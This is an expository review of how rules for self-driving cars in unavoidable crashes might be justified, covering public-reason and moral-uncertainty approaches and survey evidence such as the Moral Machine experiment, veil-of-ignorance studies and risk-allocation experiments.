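Harm minimisation partly meets the standard of public reason. Nearly everyone wants fewer deaths and can say so without citing a moral theory. But many citizens also believe that killing is worse than letting die, and they could reasonably reject the rule when it makes a car swerve into somebody who was in no danger.

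Brändle and Schmidt give one example of a rule that a rich consensus might support, without defending it in detail. The car must keep its original direction unless turning would significantly reduce the risk to whoever is worst off. In the tunnel case, somebody dies either way, so the car stays on course and hits the child. It also stays on course when the choice is between one occupant and three pedestrians, because the worst-off person faces certain death either way. Since the rule doesn't take into account how many people die, it would lead to 300 deaths in the earlier example of 100 such dilemmas a year, compared with 100 under harm minimisation. A society could adopt it only if its citizens were willing to accept those 200 additional deaths a year to avoid redirecting harm.

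If citizens share only a few vague principles, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. They have reservations about this because traffic law is full of phrases such as "anticipatory driving" that people understand but programmers cannot easily translate into code, and because copying human rules wastes the chance to write better ones. Citizens might not agree on enough even for this stopgap, for example if they cannot agree on how good a driver the car must match. In that case self-driving vehicles might not be permissible at all.

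This possible veto is the theory's weak point for a regulator, who usually has to make a decision. Researchers can also be wrong about which commitments citizens share, and citizens who share two commitments may still weigh them differently. Much of the argument over crash rules is about this difference in weighting.

The theory favours a mandate, because everyone must be able to accept a rule about who may endanger whom. Brändle and Schmidt imagine a Kantian who cannot in conscience ride in a utilitarian car and who, as such cars become normal, has no other way to travel. A personal setting would let the Kantian travel by car again, but other people's cars could still sacrifice the Kantian as a pedestrian. Settings that only place greater demands on the owner avoid this problem. On this view, rules would naturally vary by region, since each society has its own consensus, and Brändle and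 Schmidt accept that different readings of basic rights could lead to incompatible requirements for imported vehicles.

### Testing public preferences against moral theories

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) give public opinion a larger role. They reject simply following it, because people may well prefer to save members of their own ethnic group, and no amount of support would make that acceptable. But they argue that ignoring the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They also reject leaving the matter to moral theory, because the theories conflict and rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions.

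Their procedure adapts reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method in which one person normally adjusts their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and the aim is a defensible policy rather than a final moral theory. The procedure works as follows.

1. Researchers collect public preferences and screen them. They discard answers that change with the wording, the order of the questions or the respondent's mood, and they check that the sample represents the population. Where possible they compare what people say with what people do. The gap can be wide: in surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive one do so.
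2. Where feasible, citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the issue, which clarifies what people mean and what principles lie behind their answers.
3. Policymakers, with experts and lay members, test the screened preferences against the moral theories that philosophers regard as serious candidates. The more theories a preference fits, the stronger its claim to shape the law.
4. The resulting policy goes into the ordinary democratic process. Once vehicles are in use, auditors check that what they do still makes ethical sense.

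Savulescu and colleagues apply this approach to four preferences, using three moral theories. Three of the preferences come from the Moral Machine and one, about disability, comes from a separate study. A Kantian holds that equal dignity forbids trading some people off against others. A utilitarian wants the greatest total well-being. A contractualist asks what people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the crash.

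| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Rejects, on a strict reading | Accepts | Accepts | Kept |
| Save women before men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Filtered out |
| Save the young before the old | Rejects | Accepts | Probably accepts if the age gap is large | Open |
| Save people without disabilities first | Rejects | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Accepts only for very severe disability | Open |

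Public preferences, however widely held, cannot overrule the moral theories where those theories agree. When the theories reasonably disagree, the public gets a much bigger say, and policymakers can give more weight to the theories that better reflect its views. This is partly why the number of people affected still counts. A strict Kantian refusal to count people is far from what most people think.

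The result depends heavily on which theories are included. If Leben's rule of protecting whoever would fare worst replaced this contractualism, the support for saving more people would be much less secure. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. Preferences about age are of this kind, and they are among those a regulator would most want help with.

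They are firmer about user choice than about regional rules. They expect owners to program their cars to save people like themselves or, more likely, their own families, and would let the government use incentives or even coercion if the public will not buy more ethical cars. They note that the strongest preferences differ from place to place, so a regulator has to choose between global and local opinion. The method seems to allow a mixed answer, in which no country may rank people by sex but each country decides for itself about age.

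### Acting on several theories at once

A regulator who cannot decide between moral theories can treat the problem as one of uncertainty. In Baum and Slavkovik's formal version, the regulator assigns each theory a credence, meaning a probability of being right, and each option has a value under each theory. An option's expected moral value is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the theory's credence, and the car takes the option with the highest expected moral value. The full formula also averages over uncertainty about the facts, such as whether the shape ahead is a person.

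Suppose a car must either hit three people in the road or swerve and hit one on the pavement. The regulator has 60% credence in a theory that only counts deaths, which favours swerving by 2 units, one for each net life saved. It has 40% credence in a theory that it is wrong to kill someone who was safe. If the second theory favours staying on course by 2 units, the car swerves, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is more than 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If it favours staying by 4 units, the car stays, because 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 is more than 1.2. The result depends on how many lives saved would outweigh one wrongful killing, and the two theories have no common unit for making that comparison. A theory that forbids such killing absolutely would decide the outcome at any credence above zero, which is the same problem that protected values raise.

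The method also requires a choice about whose credences to use. Using the regulator's would produce a mandate based on one official's view of ethics. A government could instead use the share of citizens who hold each theory, and the shares would differ by region. The method would then become a vote again, but one that takes account of the strength of each view. Each user could also enter their own credences, which would be a more elaborate ethical knob with the same problem about bystanders.

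Savulescu and colleagues argue that under moral uncertainty, a policy has an extra justification if it fits most of the serious moral theories. This approach requires no calculation or common unit for comparing theories, but it cannot account for whether a policy is slightly or seriously wrong under the theories it conflicts with.

### Leaving it to chance

A lottery is another way to avoid choosing between people, or between theories. The philosopher John Taurek suggested that someone who can rescue either one person or five should toss a coin, because this gives each of the six an equal chance of being rescued. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only 2 of 109 participants chose the coin toss, while 107 saved the five. But participants tended to prefer the coin when the choice was between two infants, one of whom would live to 40 and the other to 41.

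That makes a coin toss a plausible mandatory rule when the same number of people are at risk on each side, as in the tunnel case, but a poor one when the numbers differ. In the earlier 100 dilemmas with one occupant against three pedestrians, 100 people would die under harm minimisation. On average, 200 would die with a fair coin and 150 with a lottery weighted by numbers, which spares the pedestrians three times out of four.

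A government could also choose between rules by lottery. In the cycle above, a car facing a crash would have a 35% chance of following harm minimisation, a 33% chance of following bystander protection and a 32% chance of staying in lane. A lottery avoids the cycle, and each group's preferred rule would apply in proportion to the group's size, so a 40% minority would get its rule in 40% of disputed cases instead of none. Every car would run the same lottery, so this would still be a single mandate with no settings for owners to choose, though a region could set its own odds. But other road users could not predict what a car would do, and a family that asked why a car had turned towards their child would be told that the rule was chosen at random. Some draws would also apply a rule that most citizens reject.

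## What large surveys show about agreement and disagreement

Several of the theoretical arguments depend on guesses about the public, such as how selfishly people would choose and which commitments they share. Surveys can test some of these guesses.

### Approving of a car without buying it

Between June and November 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran the six online surveys reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited 1,928 U.S. residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each of them 25 cents.

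In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but respondents strongly preferred the sacrifice when at least five lives were at stake. Most of these respondents would therefore protect the occupant in a tunnel case with one adult in the road.

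The third survey (259 people) asked some participants to imagine a family member in the car with them. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. An algorithm that killed the car's passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

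The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, though people were more willing to have it enforced for algorithms than for human drivers. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

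These are ratings, so 21 does not mean that 21% of people would buy the car, and they date from 2015.

### What a delay would cost

The researchers worry that a mandate could kill more people than it saves by slowing the adoption of cars that might eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would cut this to 1,000, and a harm-minimisation mandate would prevent 100 of those each year. The last figure is generous if dilemma situations are rare. If the mandate delays the switch by one year, 9,000 more people die, and the mandate would take 90 years to save that many. Over 20 years it would save 2,000 lives, enough to offset a delay of less than 12 weeks.

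This is a strong argument against requiring early buyers to accept a car that may sacrifice them, but a much weaker one against other mandates. The surveys did not cover a law that makes every car brake and stay in its lane, or one that bans ranking people by sex, and neither would give buyers the same reason to avoid self-driving cars. The argument also depends on people buying their own vehicles. Someone who hails a self-driving taxi compares fares and waiting times, and may never learn which rule it follows for distributing harm. Delaying adoption also does less harm as more people adopt the cars, so a government could leave the rule open at first and tighten it once most cars drive themselves.

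### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a public website, launched in June 2016, to study how opinion varies around the world, which surveys of a few hundred Americans cannot show. The site collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: more people against fewer, younger against older, women against men, fit people against large people, higher social status against lower, and humans against pets. The thirteenth was completely random. The software picked between one and five characters for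 each side from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a female executive and a cat.

For every dilemma, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. The randomization let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered, averaged over all the others.

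Their effect size is a difference between two probabilities. For age it is 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older one. Because a visitor had to spare exactly one group, the two probabilities add up to 1, so about 75% of choices spared the young and 25% spared the old. The table shows the same calculation for the nine effect sizes that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*.

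| Preference | Effect size | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit people over large people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

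Awad and colleagues propose the top three preferences as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics, although German law forbids vehicles to act on the third. They consider the bottom two too weak to matter much for policy. A regulator could reasonably conclude that these two matter a great deal, because any rule has to settle whether to favor passengers or pedestrians and whether to swerve or stay in lane, and opinion on both is almost evenly divided. A car may not be able to tell a pedestrian's age or social status, but it can detect who is inside it and whether it is about to leave its lane.

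### Three groups of countries

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their nine effect sizes. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

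Respondents in the Southern cluster had the strongest preference for sparing the young, and those in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker one than respondents elsewhere. The preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people more strongly than the other clusters did, and favoured humans over pets less strongly. All three clusters had about the same weak preference for sparing pedestrians and the same moderate preference for sparing people who obey the law.

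These clusters would be awkward to use as jurisdictions. France is in the Southern cluster while Germany and Spain are in the Western one, so the European Union has members in both. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups instead of three, France was grouped with Hungary, Morocco and Mongolia.

Differences between countries also correlate with their institutions and culture. People in countries with stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and people in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. In countries with greater economic inequality, people had a stronger preference for saving executives over homeless people. If each country's cars followed local opinion, poor pedestrians would get the least protection where they are already worst off.

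### Disagreement between countries and within them

The clusters can make countries look further apart than they are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers standardised each effect, so a country's score measures its distance from the average relative to how much countries vary on that effect. If countries hardly vary, even a small difference produces a large score.

The unstandardised figures are closer together. In the supplement's chart of 130 countries, the age effect appears to run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means that between 70% and 80% of choices spare the young. Two random answers to age dilemmas conflict 42% of the time if both come from a country at 70%, 32% if both come from a country at 80%, and 38% if one comes from each. The last figure is almost exactly the average of the other two, so knowing that two people live in different countries barely helps predict whether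 they will disagree.

Varying the rules by region would not help much with this kind of disagreement. If both countries adopted the majority's view, they would have the same rule, and the minority in each would still object. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses Moral Machine scores for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. In all four, the balance of opinion favours the many, the young and people of higher status, though the strength of these preferences differs. That difference could still matter when considerations conflict. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, two countries that both favour the young might reach different verdicts.

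People can give conflicting answers in the Moral Machine without disagreeing about age. Someone who always keeps the car in its lane, for example, will spare the old about half the time without having any view about age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked people in the United States and Britain directly how to program cars. When there were only two options, 96.1% chose to save children over the elderly and 99.6% chose to save more lives over fewer. For age, that near-unanimity disappeared when people could also choose equal treatment. Much of the disagreement within countries may therefore be about whether a car should consider age at all, which the Moral Machine could not detect.

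Demographic differences don't explain the disagreement either. Almost 493,000 visitors gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics had a large effect, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is not essential information for policymakers, but they compared group averages, which don't show how much people within each group disagree. If a quarter of men and a quarter of women reject a rule, the two averages are the same, yet a quarter of the population opposes the rule. That opposition matters to anyone deciding between a mandate and personal settings.

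A second study from the same website, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), used ordinary trolley cases with no cars. Participants judged three ways of sacrificing one person to save five. "Switch" is Thomson's bystander case, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. In "Loop", the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person on it. In "Footbridge", the bystander pushes a large person into the boxcar's path.

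On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. This supports the idea that people everywhere distinguish between redirecting a harm and using someone as a means. Switch is the closest of the three to a swerving car, and even there about one person in five rejected the sacrifice.

Willingness to accept the sacrifice varied between countries, but Awad and colleagues found that earlier research had probably exaggerated the gap between East and West. That research often compared the United States with China or Japan. Americans are among the most willing in the West, while people in China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia. Other Asian countries differ widely from one another.

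Acceptance was higher in societies where people can easily form new relationships (the correlation for Switch was 0.67). The researchers suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the variation between countries may reflect what people feel safe saying. Rahwan said in a release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to claim a clear causal link.

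### Who answered, and what they could say

The Moral Machine's respondents came to the site because it went viral, not because anyone selected them. About 70% were men, mostly university-educated and in their 20s and 30s. Some countries had barely more than 100 respondents. In the 42-country study, which had the same problem, 36% of the participants who described themselves were young, university-educated men.

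Awad and colleagues tested how much the makeup of their sample mattered in the United States by reweighting the answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. Eight of the nine effects hardly changed, the exception being the preference for pedestrians over passengers. Reweighting is limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because it assumes that a 60-year-old woman who found the site thinks like one who did not. They add that the country-level results fit independent measures of culture, which random noise would not do, and that getting representative samples for nine factors in so many countries would be practically impossible.

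They also defend the sample by saying it resembles the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That would reassure a carmaker more than a legislator, because the rule also affects pedestrians who will never buy a self-driving car.

The question format limited the answers too. Visitors could not choose to leave the matter to chance or say they were unsure. The drawings also showed with certainty who everyone was and who would die. The researchers call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

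Paulo and colleagues partly defend such artificial cases, arguing that the contrast between answers to similar cases is what matters. If people change their answer when only the victims' ages change, then age matters to them, however odd the scenario. This seems right, but we cannot tell from such comparisons how much extra risk people would impose on a 70-year-old to reduce the risk to a child, and a real car would be trading risks of that kind.

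### National surveys and the Australian study

Survey results differ on whether driverless cars should favor occupants or pedestrians, a question on which reweighting also made a difference. Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* (2022) found that more Americans would put the people inside the car first than would put those outside it first, and that many were unsure. The Moral Machine found a slight preference for pedestrians. The 2015 surveys suggest that the number of pedestrians at risk explains part of the difference, since few people approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but most approved when it would save ten.

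Pew Research Center's results also show why a mostly male sample is a concern. In the same research, 27% of men but only 15% of women said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing the road with driverless cars.

Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed Australian adults about six dilemmas, and the results seem at first to contradict the earlier work. Each description explained who was legally at fault. In five of the six cases, the most popular answer was to let the car choose at random among the justifiable outcomes.

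The exception resembles Goodall's helmet example. A pallet falls from a truck, and the car can hit it, killing the car's passenger, or swerve into one of two motorcyclists. The first has no helmet and would die, while the second wears full protective gear and would be severely injured. Most respondents chose to hit the second rider, even though he had taken precautions.

When Rafiee set the random option aside, respondents preferred to confine harm to whoever had caused the danger. They would have the car hit five people crossing illegally rather than swerve into one innocent cyclist. Rafiee concludes that Australians put lawfulness above the number of people harmed and that harm minimisation does not fit their views.

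The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper gives neither the number of respondents nor the percentages behind its rankings. Telling respondents that the five pedestrians were at fault, and that the car could lawfully continue, may have influenced their answers. The design also cannot separate the effect of the number of people at risk from the effect of their legal claims, because four of the six cases put equal numbers at risk and in both others the smaller group had the better legal claim. A random choice is less surprising when the numbers are equal. In the study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, where the choice was between five lives and one, almost nobody wanted a coin toss.

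The preference for saving more people has held up best of the early findings. It appears in the American surveys, the Moral Machine, the trolley cases and Bigman and Gray's direct questions. Rafiee's results suggest that it weakens when the larger group is to blame, and the fairly strong preference for sparing lawful pedestrians in the Moral Machine is consistent with that. Support for protecting pedestrians at the occupant's expense is much less stable, and a mandate to minimise harm would sometimes require this tradeoff.

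### Whether preferences should guide the law

Some critics object to consulting surveys at all. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a preference is a fact about a person, that adding up millions of preferences only produces another fact, and that it is a fallacy to infer what a car ought to do from facts alone. People may also answer from prejudice, which would then become part of the car's design. John Harris compares the method to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be.

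Paulo and colleagues think Harris goes too far in criticizing the Moral Machine. Harris complains that it ignores existing law, but legislatures change the law, and they may consult the public when they do. Experts are not an obvious alternative to the public, because studies have found that the wording and order of cases influence moral philosophers' judgments too. Paulo and colleagues would still discount some majorities. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly, the result reflects who voted more than what is right.

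The Moral Machine researchers claim less than these exchanges suggest. They write that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of public preferences, and that nobody should treat their data as the final word. Bonnefon later explained that the aim was never to decide by poll what cars should do. He regretted that Germany's ethics commission had given citizens no chance to state their preferences, especially on points where its experts disagreed.

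"The Moral Machine Experiment" recommends using surveys partly to anticipate public backlash. A government that gives children no special protection should expect a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child, and should have its explanation ready. A survey can help with this even if the public is wrong, so the objection that preferences are not principles does not apply. But predicting public reaction requires a representative sample and realistic questions, which are the Moral Machine's weakest points.

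Using the scores as a target is harder to defend. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* had four large language models decide whom a robot should help in dementia care, tutoring and a hotel evacuation. It then checked whether the models' choices varied between the four countries in the same order as the Moral Machine scores. The two orders hardly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would be a perfect match. The audit treats this as a failure of cultural sensitivity. But people gave those answers about cars with failed brakes, and may want something else from a tutor. A robot that followed the scores would also favour people of higher status in all four countries, most strongly in Mexico.

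## Experiments that change the question people are asked

The Moral Machine made every visitor choose whom a car should kill, so a visitor who thought age should not matter had no way to say so. When researchers later posed similar dilemmas in other formats, some of the preferences the Moral Machine recorded almost vanished.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited people in the United States and Britain who roughly matched each population by age, sex and ethnicity. They randomly split the 2,352 who passed their attention checks into two groups. One group (1,129 people) had to say which of two kinds of people a self-driving car should kill. The other (1,223 people) could also answer that the car should treat both kinds equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose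 equal treatment.

In the Moral Machine, only about 56% of choices favoured women, probably because the cases also differed in other ways and visitors could base their choices on those differences. Someone who is nearly indifferent between saving a man and saving a woman may still pick the woman if the two differ only in gender. A forced choice shows which option people prefer, but it can make a slight preference look strong.

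Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, objected that the options favouring one group stated that the car would kill the other, while "treat equally" did not mention killing. They pointed out that "treat equally" could have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly tested for this by asking 843 Americans whether a car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

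The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine preferences, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although visitors' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status. Awad and colleagues suspect that those choices about status reflected an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on. The settings for age, number of lives and lawful crossing still clearly favoured the young, the larger group and the law-abiding. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier answers, which may have kept some people from changing it, but the pattern was similar among those who had moved that slider.

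### Equal treatment still needs a rule

A programmer cannot code "treat them equally" without a more specific rule, because if a car must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring their sex does not determine which one it hits. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore replaced this third option with concrete rules. They gave 102 people three dilemmas: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

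The table compares the share of people who chose the impartial option in the three formats.

| Impartial option offered | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A concrete rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring sex is high in every format. For social status, 73.5% chose a concrete impartial rule, somewhat fewer than had wanted the car to ignore status in Bigman and Gray's second format. The majority reverses on age, with 58.8% of the answers in the 2025 experiment saving the child. The small sample alone can't explain such a large drop in support for ignoring age, although the participants differed as well as the wording. Many people seem to support ignoring age in principle, but not once they see that a child may die as a result.

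Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, chosen 76% of the time when offered, compared with 67% for a random choice and 61% for alternating. Paulo and colleagues think people like it because nobody deliberately decides to kill anyone. Staying on course is close to the "brake and stay in lane" rule that a regulator might mandate. But if a car is about to hit a mother and her child and could save either one by swerving, staying on course kills both. The car then needs a combined rule, such as saving as many people as possible and choosing at random between options that save the same number.

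### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Mayer (2022), in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, varied the participant's role instead of the answers. Participants saw overhead drawings of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle and one or more people on a single-lane road. They chose whether the car should sacrifice whoever was inside it or whoever was on the road. Mayer randomly assigned each participant to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Two experiments had one passenger and one to ten pedestrians, and two had one pedestrian and one to ten passengers. In each pair, one experiment used mainly students and the other members of research panels.

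In all four experiments, people judging as passengers were the least willing to sacrifice those in the car, people judging as pedestrians were the most willing, and observers came in between. All three groups became more willing to save the larger side as its numbers grew. When five or more pedestrians were at risk, observers gave similar answers to people judging as pedestrians. But people judging as passengers were less willing than those judging as pedestrians to sacrifice those in the car, even to save ten people.

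In the second pair of experiments, most participants protected the pedestrian when there was one person on each side. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, which reports the same four experiments, describes a similar finding by Frank and colleagues that most people saved the pedestrian even when judging as the passenger. These results conflict with the 2015 American surveys, where only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. The studies differ in date, participants and format, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

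In another experiment, Mayer tested whether people exaggerate their willingness to die for others in order to look good, and found no sign of it. Two further experiments changed who was driving. Participants judged the same action, with the same consequences, as less morally justifiable when a self-driving car performed it than when a human driver did. Presenting the car as more humanlike narrowed the gap. A regulator who copies what the public accepts from human drivers may therefore face more criticism than expected.

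Opinion may also depend on what the law already requires. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang 2019) describes a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and must either hit two cyclists or crash and sacrifice its passenger. Huang offers evidence that the law's presence can influence people's moral intuitions about such a sacrifice. If so, surveys taken before a country legislates are a poor guide to how people will judge the rule once it is in force.

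### Not knowing who you will be

If people favour whichever role they are given, one remedy is not to tell them their role. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned Rawls's thought experiment into an exercise. In one experiment, with 735 participants, a car with one passenger is heading for nine pedestrians and can save them only by swerving into a wall, which kills the passenger. Participants imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and said what they would want the car to do for purely selfish reasons. They then gave their moral judgment of the ordinary dilemma. A control group did the same exercise but imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger.

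People who had imagined equal chances were more likely to approve of a car that minimised harm. Huang and colleagues attribute this effect to impartial thinking, and report that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities and general perspective-taking cannot explain it. They found similar effects in a medical dilemma and in a real decision about which of two charities should receive a donation.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that many people regard principles chosen this way as fair, because nobody can tailor them to their own position. But the paper deals with general principles, and a procedure can be fair between people and still favour one moral theory. The table shows how much depends on exactly what the veil hides.

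| What participants know about their position | Chance of dying if the car swerves | Chance of dying if it stays on course |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being each of the ten people | 10% | 90% |
| Equal chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing, not even the odds | Unknown | Unknown |

Huang and colleagues used the version in which participants have an equal chance of being each person involved. Anyone who wants to survive should then choose the manoeuvre that kills fewer people, so selfishness and harm minimisation lead to the same choice. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that participants are told to be selfish and that the harm-minimising option is also the safer one for them.

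The researchers prefer the version with equal chances for each role, in which selfishness favours neither option. People who considered both roles in this way were still more supportive of harm-minimising cars than people who saw only the passenger's side, and the gap between the car they approved of and the car they would buy disappeared. Support for saving the larger group is therefore not just a product of favourable odds. But this version is also biased, because it gives the one passenger as much weight as all nine pedestrians together. And real buyers know who will be in the car, so they have no reason to do the exercise before buying.

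Rawls's own veil also hides the odds, and he thought that people behind it would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. That rule gives no answer here, because somebody dies either way. The equal-chance version comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that it leads people to choose whatever is best on average. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) compared both veils in a study of 239 Italians and added an option that followed Rawls's rule. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning affected participants' moral judgments, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they learned about their position. Support for harm minimisation fell when participants' own lives were involved.

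In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. That conclusion seems too strong. Participants behind the veil are thinking about their chance of survival, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether the car swerved into someone who was safe or whether a pedestrian ran out against a red light. Many opponents of harm minimisation care about these things, and the exercise leaves them out. The exercise would also favour a child over a 70-year-old, since a selfish person would rather risk losing ten years of life than seventy. That conflicts with the equal treatment most people chose in Bigman and Gray's experiments.

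The veil-of-ignorance exercise is better as a test of self-interest. Someone who opposes harm minimisation only because they expect to be in the car should drop the objection when asked to imagine not knowing whether they will be in it. But the exercise gives them no reason to change their mind if they object because they think killing is worse than letting die.

### Small risks instead of certain deaths

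All these dilemmas involve certain death, which ordinary driving almost never does. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gave a German sample a task closer to everyday traffic. Participants saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. A crash would kill everyone in the vehicles involved, but it was very unlikely in any position. Moving the car closer to one road user raised the chance of hitting them, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

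Each participant saw one of 29 versions of the scene. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist, and told some participants to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Of the 4,104 people who began, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and completed the survey, so the final group may be less representative than the original sample.

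If participants had only wanted to avoid collisions, they would have left the car in the middle. On average, they did so when each neighbouring car held one person. When one neighbouring car held more people than the other, they moved the car towards the emptier one, by roughly two steps for each additional person. This is a modest shift, which comes to eight or nine steps out of 99 with five people on one side and one on the other.

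In a made-up example, a self-driving car with one passenger travels between a car carrying five people on its left and a car carrying one person on its right. In the middle position, its chance of hitting each car is one in a million per trip. A crash on the left kills six people and a crash on the right kills two, so the expected toll is 8 deaths per million trips. Moving right might cut the chance of a crash on the left to 0.6 in a million and raise the chance on the right to 1.6 in a million. Expected deaths would then fall to 6.8 per million trips, but the passenger's own risk of dying would rise from 2 to 2.2 in a million.

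Participants accepted this kind of tradeoff even when they imagined themselves as the passenger, choosing positions that did not differ significantly from those of participants who were only observing. They also seem to have understood what they were giving up. When Krügel and Uhl asked 51 participants to put the car where their own risk was lowest, the average position was almost exactly in the middle.

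Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of harm-minimising cars but did not want to buy one. The dilemma is weaker when people are asked about small risks instead of sacrifice. Buyers have a strong reason to refuse a car if they picture it driving them into a wall, but much less reason if it only leaves a little more room beside a full minibus, because the added risk to them is tiny. Krügel and Uhl compare this to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people are more willing to attempt if they think they may survive. This suggests that regulators would meet less resistance to a mandatory rule about distances than to one about whom to sacrifice, even if both rest on the same principle.

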